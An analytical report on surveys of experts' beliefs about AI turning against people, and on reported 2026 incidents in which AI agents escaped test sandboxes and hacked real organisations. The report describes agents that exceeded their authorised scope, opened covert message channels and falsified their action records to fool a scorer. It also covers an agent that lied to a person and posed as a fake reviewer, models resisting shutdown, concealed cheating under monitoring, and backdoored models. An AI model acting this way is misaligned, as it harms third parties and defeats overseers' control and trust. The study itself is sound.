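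None of these explanations requires the model to be alive, so each counts against Andreessen's argument that only a living thing could act against its owners. The fix depends on which explanation is right. Clearer instructions would solve a wording problem, but correcting a habit would require changes to training, such as rewarding models for stopping when asked.

Researchers could test for a survival motive by announcing a shutdown after a model has finished all its work. If it still resisted, an unfinished task couldn't be the reason. To test for a habit, a developer could make it unmistakable that the shutdown takes priority and compare copies of a model saved before and after reinforcement learning. Only the companies that train the leading models have those copies.

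## How common these beliefs are among engineers, founders and investors

Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun have explained what they think an AI might or might not want, but their interviews and essays can't show how many of their colleagues agree. Surveys could show this, but most surveys of people who work on AI cover academics. The questions are usually about how likely a catastrophe is, when advanced AI will arrive, or what people worry about most, and rarely about why an AI would turn against anyone.

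### Tools and agents

The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to measuring how common these beliefs are. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) took part. All had graduate training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most invitations went to authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

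Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three of the statements concern what an AI will want and whether people can stop it:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Academics' average | Industry average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
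| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |

People who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People who held it usually wanted advanced AI sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" view is that drives for self-preservation will emerge and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

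Field's evidence for these two distinct worldviews is a set of correlations between answers, some as weak as 0.25. At that strength, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people must combine the two views. For example, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

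Safety researchers differed little from the others about self-preservation but disagreed sharply with them about the off switch. So the main disagreement seems to be about whether people could stop an AI that protected itself, rather than whether it would try to. Safety researchers see the two questions as closely linked, because an AI that plans and has a reason to keep running also has a reason to disable its off switch.

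The groups were tiny, though. The published percentages are consistent with 86 people stating their occupation, including 14 in industry and eight in AI safety. Judging by the safety researchers' averages, only seven of them rated the statements. Their average on self-preservation would no longer be higher if two or three of them had each answered one step lower. The gap over the off switch is more reliable, because their average of 1.29 means that at least five of the seven strongly disagreed.

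The industry group, with 14 people, is too small to represent working engineers. Even if Field had chosen them at random, a percentage based on their answers could easily be wrong by 25 points. On average, its members leaned towards agreeing both that AIs will have no drives of their own and that drives will emerge in them. Either the group was divided or some members had no settled theory.

The word "spontaneously" also makes the 51% hard to interpret. It suggests that a drive appears by itself once a machine is intelligent enough, as in the awakening story. According to instrumental convergence, though, an AI protects itself because staying on helps with some other goal. Someone who accepts that argument could reasonably reject Field's statement, while someone whose ideas come from the *Terminator* films could accept it. Experiments can't yet settle who is right because, Uuk and colleagues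 conclude, existing tests can't distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler behaviour triggered by the test scenario.

Some participants also wrote down what they considered the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that AIs will develop consciousness and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another named the belief that people can turn off a misbehaving AI, and a third wrote that current language models have no "intrinsic motivations or objectives". These answers reveal more about motives than the ratings do, but Field published only a selection, so readers can't tell how common each one was.

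### The misquoted 21%

Field misstates the paper's best-known result in its abstract, writing that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. According to the body of the paper, 21% knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. So at least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the true share is higher because some of the 63% knew the name.

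The paper's discussion section repeats the mistake, and others have copied it. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 21% of AI researchers have heard of the concept. The Right Questions (2026) claims more broadly that most of the people racing hardest to build advanced AI "have never heard the argument" for expecting disaster. Field's survey can't support this, since it included very few people from industry and measured whether participants knew certain terms. An engineer can understand why a robot might resist shutdown without knowing the researchers' term for it.

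### Does knowing the arguments cause concern?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

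The correlations behind these comparisons are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The safety researchers may account for part of this correlation, because they know the terms and are concerned about the risks. Only about 23 people knew instrumental convergence well, so safety researchers could make up a third of them.

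People might also read about AI risk because they are already worried, rather than become worried by reading. Someone who finds AI frightening has more reason to look up instrumental convergence than someone who thinks the subject is silly.

Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped distinguish these possibilities. Each participant read one of four short texts, then rated the statements again. The texts were an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic account of near-future AI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants liked Russell's text best, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the four texts.

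This is evidence against the idea that a few minutes of reading will change an expert's mind, but weaker evidence about longer study. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Why researchers rejected the arguments in 2022

Field based the nine statements on objections from earlier interviews by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, Gates found 92 of them through a random selection of papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked only in academia, and just over a fifth only in industry.

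Of the participants, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) commented on a smaller set of 11 interviews and added that most of the conference authors hadn't thought much about the world fifty years ahead.

Gates then put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. Opinion was divided on both. The most common reasons for rejecting the first were:

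- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of building AI.
- Tests will reveal failures before a system reaches the real world.
- Designers won't choose an objective that causes the problem.
- People are imperfectly aligned with one another too, and perfect alignment isn't necessary.

Researchers who rejected the second argument most often replied that nobody would design an objective that created such an incentive, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. LeCun gave Russell a similar answer, comparing safeguards to the brakes on a car. Andreessen's claim that only living things have goals was not among the most common objections, so the researchers who dismissed the danger mostly had better reasons than his.

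The interviews also give some evidence that scepticism does not come from ignorance. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, including 30 who had never heard of AI alignment. Those who had heard of it were only somewhat more likely to accept the argument.

Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. A long conversation may therefore persuade people better than a short text. However, Gates had no comparison group, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have exaggerated its effect.

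The interviews are now mainly of historical interest, because they took place months before ChatGPT was released. 22% of participants thought humanity would never build AI with roughly human-level general abilities, most often because they couldn't see how the methods of the time would lead there. Some would probably answer differently after seeing what AI agents could do in 2026.

### What researchers worry about most

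A much larger survey from University College London asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 3,718 answers from June and July 2024. They sorted them by hand into categories, and an answer could belong to as many as three:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
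| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Loss of human agency | 1.0% |

At most 12% of researchers named anything close to an AI acting against people, counting the last four rows and the 1.6% who mentioned unspecified dangers. One respondent dismissed a rogue AI like HAL or Skynet and worried instead about people using "way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit". Even among researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't.

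This survey measured priorities, not beliefs. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might still worry more about losing their job next year. The title of the Intelligibberish article doesn't reflect this difference: 3% of researchers named existential risk as their *main* worry. The subtitle of Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has a similar problem ("Our survey suggests not"). But Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, also writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

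### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts received survey answers from 2,778 researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey asked three versions of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third.

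O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. Others made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. He thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required him to assume someone would eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

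Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received support from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered some of these objections in *FAQ* (2025). The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the extinction questions. Researchers who had given little thought to smarter-than-human AI gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

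These are good replies to the charge that worried people dominated the sample, but they are less useful against the complaint about framing, which the survey's own results partly support. The version with the 10% median asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is one of several ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the numbers.

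Grace also criticised the University College London survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for her own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. The 4% figure counts only the 4,260 who ended up in the final data, so it is the better measure of how much of the invited group the results represent.

The two surveys conflict less than the dispute suggests, because researchers in both were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI rebelling, even though many also thought a catastrophe was possible. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven possible harms, and 86% of respondents thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern.

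Three further questions in the AI Impacts survey are relevant to the researchers' threat models:

- After reading a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. They didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.
- Participants judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only one with a median answer below an even chance.
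- Asked how far people's concerns about AI come from misunderstanding the research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

The answer about gaining power comes closest to testing belief in instrumental convergence, but it covers only what an AI would do, not why. Someone who expects machines to grow ambitious could give the same answer as someone who expects them to need computing power for a task.

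### Inside the AI companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Field interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, and one was a start-up founder. The interviews were about automating AI research, which 20 participants considered one of the most severe and urgent risks.

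Their reasons were mostly about speed and power. Eighteen said that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, and 17 feared that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Six worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lasting advantage. None of the main concerns involved an AI's pride, resentment or consciousness, although the interviewer didn't ask directly about motives.

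The founder doubted that companies would keep their best models secret, because they have to raise billions of dollars from investors and show growing revenue. This theory is about the motives of companies rather than those of an AI.

What people say about AI danger may also depend on where they work. All participants at leading AI companies reported regular internal discussions of self-improving AI, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. An academic said raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptical participants noted that companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Survey answers from either group could therefore reflect what is acceptable to say at work as well as what people believe.

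### No data on founders and investors

No published survey appears to cover founders' or investors' views on why an AI would turn against people. Investors have answered a survey on responsible AI, but it is more about their investment decisions than their views on what an AI might want. There is almost as little evidence on working engineers, because the large surveys recruit people who have published research papers, and many engineers who build AI products never publish one. In the University College London sample, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

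Nobody therefore knows what share of founders expect an AI to become conscious, or how many investors agree with Andreessen. Averages for academics are a poor substitute, because founders and investors have different incentives and probably learn about AI from different people.

A better survey would ask for predictions, such as whether an AI that blocks its own shutdown during a task would still resist after finishing it. Respondents who believe in a survival drive should say yes. Other questions could vary whether the AI is conscious or knows that it is more capable than its owners. Researchers could compare the answers with the results of experiments on real models. They would need a random sample of about 385 founders to estimate a percentage to within five points, and many would probably not reply.

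### What famous people's statements can show

Without such a survey, people often treat the best-known technologists as representative of the rest. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the University College London researchers complaining that the range of views in the field is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Reporters are also more likely to repeat a warning about demons than a careful remark about training objectives, so even a famous person's public record overrepresents their most striking explanations.

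Financial interest also makes it harder to judge how common these beliefs are, because a warning about AI's dangers can advertise how powerful a company's product is. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

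But companies can also profit from reassuring people about AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large AI models, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, and compared it to a microwave oven. By late 2024, most heads of the largest technology companies had publicly dismissed or played down the risk of extinction. If fear of AI were mainly a sales technique, we would expect more of these executives to use it.

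*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that executives' motives reveal little about the danger. This is right, but motives do matter when judging what executives really believe. Yudkowsky and Soares have an interest too, since they have a book to sell, though they were warning about AI long before they wrote it.

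Both sides also quote selectively. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race, cites Altman's remark that superintelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It doesn't mention that he wrote this in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, or that he added that other threats were more certain to happen. A sceptic could instead quote him from November 2023, when he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. The proposal also cites the 38% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, whereas sceptics prefer the 3% from University College London.

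The book's website contrasts Altman's 2015 post with his 2023 testimony to Congress, which listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but not extinction. He signed the extinction statement in the same month as he testified, although the contrast makes him look as though he was hiding his fears from the public. The difference is better evidence that he adapts his message to his audience than that he changed his mind.

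Public statements can still show which explanations influential people have considered. A founder who controls a large company can act on an unusual belief even if nobody else shares it. A statement is also more likely to be sincere if the speaker gave something up to make it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. That is a good reason to think he means what he says, but it doesn't show how many of his former colleagues agree with him.

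## How the AI break-ins of July 2026 were explained

Surveys rarely ask technologists why an AI would turn against people, but in the summer of 2026 many technologists tried to explain the same real event. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins on 30 July, and Meta disclosed one on 5 August. Some people blamed rebellious machines, while others blamed cheating, excessive zeal or careless engineering.

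### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an AI agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve secret text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages on an internal server and used the same server to reach the internet.

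OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The agents took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

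Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing company, Irregular, had left the connection open.

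Meta said much less about its model's break-in. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes it to a configuration error, and Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model changed the other company's internal systems. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to a log kept by the software engineer Simon Willison (2026).

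### The first explanations

The explanation that the AI had rebelled appeared mostly in headlines. *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (Cluley, 2026) collects several, including "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation". Company leaders used calmer language. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident". OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026) explained it as excessive zeal, describing models so "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark that they went to extreme lengths.

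Few founders discussed motive. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, predicted on 23 July that such attacks would become one of the most common kinds (University of Hong Kong's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says it is 'a wake-up call'* (2026)). Two days later his co-founder Clement Delangue asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million of computing power for defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) and other outlets that the incident showed how good the models had become at cybersecurity.

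John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, asked about motive. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes him asking whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking, or whether there had been "value drift" between it and the agents working under it. He also asked how it had rationalised its behaviour.

On 13 August the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) wrote that three research ideas fitted the facts equally well: reward hacking (which he called specification gaming), instrumental goals and goal misgeneralisation. He thought companies' next step should be to control their agents better, whichever explanation they accepted. Better control would help under all three, but the explanations lead to different predictions, and OpenAI and the outside investigators published enough information on 26 August to check some of those predictions.

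| Explanation | Instructions | Concealment | When the agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | The agents defy them to gain freedom or power | Mainly from people | They continue after the task is done |
| Cheating for a score | The agents break rules about method but still try to pass | From whatever assigns the score | When they think the score is safe |
| Excessive zeal | The agents read them too broadly | Little need for any | When the task is done or they learn that a target is off limits |
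| Failure to restrict access | Unclear or badly enforced | None needed | When somebody closes the access |

A failure to restrict access explains how the agents got in but not why they tried, so this explanation could be true alongside any of the other three.

### What the instructions allowed

OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Zeal alone doesn't explain this well, since the agents understood the limits and ignored them.

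A few agents refused, including one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. The investigators found only three to six examples of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none tried to do so.

Anthropic's models had a better excuse because their instructions told them to break into a machine, set no limits on where to look, and wrongly said that nothing they could reach was real. Claude Mythos 5 noticed that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the model was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

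Anthropic saw no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It says that models which recognised that a system was real continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge. Its detailed account only partly supports this. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in four runs and continued each time, but Anthropic reports only two in which it reasoned that the target company must be part of the exercise.

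### Whom the agents tried to deceive

OpenAI's agents concealed some of what they did, but the pattern fits cheating much better than rebellion. At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified part of it. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read these records to check how they had obtained the secret text. They also often tried to get around automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and the clearest cases were minor, such as labelling a malicious file as a routine diagnostic.

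The finding has an important weakness. The investigators had far more material than they could read in the six days available, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

An incident in Britain the same month also shows that an agent may deceive people without rebelling. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity test and found 19 instances of unsanctioned activity in 122 attempts. In the worst case, which Willison describes, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When somebody warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which treated a program as the obstacle to success, this agent had to get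 past a person. The institute was unsure how far the model understood that the people were real.

### Whether they stopped

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI's agents took no more than four hours to find a general way to produce the secret text. They continued for days because they thought the scorer would disqualify an answer obtained the wrong way, and they hoped that Hugging Face held clues about how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

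Nobody knows whether the agents would have stopped after finding a way to fool the scorer. Early on 12 July, a large share of them shut down at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems could have revealed wider goals, but it fell outside the dates that OpenAI let the investigators study.

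By contrast, an unreleased Claude model ended its attack when it realised that its target was real, and Google said that Gemini did the same in all three of its break-ins. If zeal for the task explains the break-ins, models should abandon the task once they understand that it has led them beyond what they were allowed to do, as these models did.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Cheating for a score is the best explanation of the Hugging Face attack, but the agents didn't behave like individuals greedy for reward. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

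| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring what was available | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would help the others learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused, and so would one with a strong drive to survive. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were near the end of their computing budgets or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But one with a very large budget left reasoned that it should sacrifice itself for the team.

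OpenAI traces the cooperation to training that rewarded agents for working together on shared tasks. The habit then spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, since a behaviour useful in training appeared where nobody wanted it. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Schulman had asked about drift between an agent and its subordinates, but here the drift came from peers with no authority over the agent.

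### The sceptical reading

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argued in July that no agent had gone rogue. He blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness", because the company had connected an unpredictable model to hacking tools, removed its usual guardrails and let it act without supervision. He cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident". Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (*Lawfare*, 2026) that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

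Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, made the fullest version of this case on 25 October. He objected even to the words "cheating" and "hacking", because the agents had followed a logical path that OpenAI had left open. He thought commentators had adopted the industry's account of how powerful its products were. His examples included a blog post that called the agents "civilizations" and Congressman Ted Lieu's statement that they had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze agents". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) attributes the "civilization" description to Dwarkesh Patel, and suggests that the message board looked like people talking because models communicate in English.

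OpenAI's own findings support much of the complaint about safeguards. Its staff had noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. Monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software setup customers get, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Higgins is also right that the outside investigators weren't allowed to examine the safeguards.

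But he is wrong that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do". OpenAI hadn't enabled communication between them, so they devised their own way to communicate. The problem also involved more than one vulnerability. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI removed exposed passwords, blocked a known route and rebuilt the server, but by 8 July agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. This is why researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone would not prevent a repeat.

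Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* had answered similar arguments in July. Its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. He also doubted that the attack was a marketing stunt, because a company would lose more from having a product nobody could control than it would gain from looking powerful.

### The TaskRabbit story

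Sceptics had reason to ask what the agents' instructions said, because an earlier story had changed completely once someone checked. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television that GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a person through the website TaskRabbit to solve it. He said that when the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

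Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compared this story with the records of the test. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person, said that it already had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They communicated with the worker on its behalf and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. OpenAI's published account, which Harari's version closely followed, left out these instructions. GPT-4 did make up the vision impairment, so the story still shows that it could produce a useful lie, but not that it devised the scheme. On 14 April 2026, Quanta corrected its own description of the researchers' role.

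In the July break-ins, Anthropic's models look less guilty in light of their instructions, which said the targets were part of a simulation. OpenAI's agents look worse, because their instructions ruled out the methods they used.

Quanta also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who rejects the argument for instrumental convergence. She points out that someone asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the resources in the world. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against her view, but it supports only part of the argument for instrumental convergence. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful later, but the agents that volunteered to end their own runs showed little sign of self-preservation.

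### The September debate

The argument reached a much larger audience in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

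On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he warned that if companies didn't put more time into safeguards, a swarm of agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. Some of OpenAI's agents had also called themselves a "swarm".

The probabilities spread more easily than the reasons behind them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained that a rogue AI might evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown, but said almost nothing about why it would want to, except that its goals might differ from human ones. ABC News defined going rogue as acting beyond the assigned task, which could mean excessive zeal, cheating or rebellion. Readers who already believed that AI had awakened or that it was greedy could therefore take the September warnings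 as support for their own explanation.

### Who changed their explanation

No prominent founder or investor appears to have publicly switched theories about why AI might turn against people because of the break-ins, though some became more worried and others less. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon seemed "spooked", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, while the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote on Stratechery that the lessons were more encouraging than people realised. In October, Yann LeCun said the agents had done what people asked, which was consistent with his older view that people supply a machine's goals. Elon Musk did start to talk about upbringing that month, but he based this on Grok's training records.

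OpenAI changed its explanation the most. In July it described the models as fixated on solving a test. By late August it had identified four causes: cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It had also found that attempts to probe OpenAI's systems became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training then reinforced them.

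Willison also changed his mind in public. He had filed the break-ins under "accidental cyberattacks", but on 8 August he wrote that the key might be that OpenAI was still training the model with reinforcement learning. He suspected that the models hadn't held back because developers add safety training later. OpenAI's report supports his point about reinforcement learning, since the misbehaviour began during training. But a lack of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the attackers also included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a finished product.

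## Which safeguards each explanation leads people to build

An explanation of why an AI would turn against people usually suggests a remedy. For example, someone who expects a machine to become conscious will look for signs of consciousness, and someone who blames greed will want to change the reward. The table pairs each popular explanation with its remedy and with the nearest threat model from safety research.

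| Explanation | Safeguard it recommends | Nearest research threat model | What the safeguard would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wakes up | Watch for signs of consciousness, or avoid designs that might produce it | Deception during training, in which behaviour can also change suddenly | A system that feels nothing and hides its goal |
| AI learns that it is superior | Built-in submission to people | Instrumental convergence | A system that has learned to look submissive |
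| AI grows greedy for reward | Change the reward, or keep the AI away from whatever assigns it | Badly specified objective | A wrong goal that earned full marks in training |
| AI goes mad | Truthfulness and consistent principles | Badly specified objective | A system with accurate beliefs and a harmful goal |
| AI is badly brought up | Training in care and good character | Goal misgeneralisation | Good character that fails in unfamiliar situations |
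| AI is only a tool | Access rules and an off switch | None, because the threat models assume that AI can have goals | A system that gets round the rules to finish its task |

People who see AI as just a tool deny the danger that safety researchers worry about most, yet their safeguards are among the most useful. Someone who agrees with Marc Andreessen might want an off switch just in case an employee gives the AI a stupid instruction. The same switch would stop an AI with a bad goal of its own, as long as the AI couldn't reach it.

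### Safeguards that work whatever the motive

A company doesn't need to know why an AI agent misbehaves to limit which files it can open, record what it does or stop a job halfway through. An agent can't use a password it doesn't have, whether it is greedy or confused. Other safeguards, such as training methods and tests for concealed goals, work only if the company is roughly right about what is going wrong.

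In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a safeguard based on a plausible explanation can backfire. A model they were training on coding tasks often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. If such thoughts cause cheating, penalising them should stop it, so the researchers reduced the model's reward when a second model detected such thoughts. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning but still cheated often, which made the cheating harder to detect.

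Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had found something similar in 2024. They trained a model to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in a prompt, then searched for other prompts that set off the same behaviour and trained it to behave well on those. The misbehaviour on the other prompts almost disappeared, but the trigger still worked nearly every time. The training meant to remove the misbehaviour had mostly taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely.

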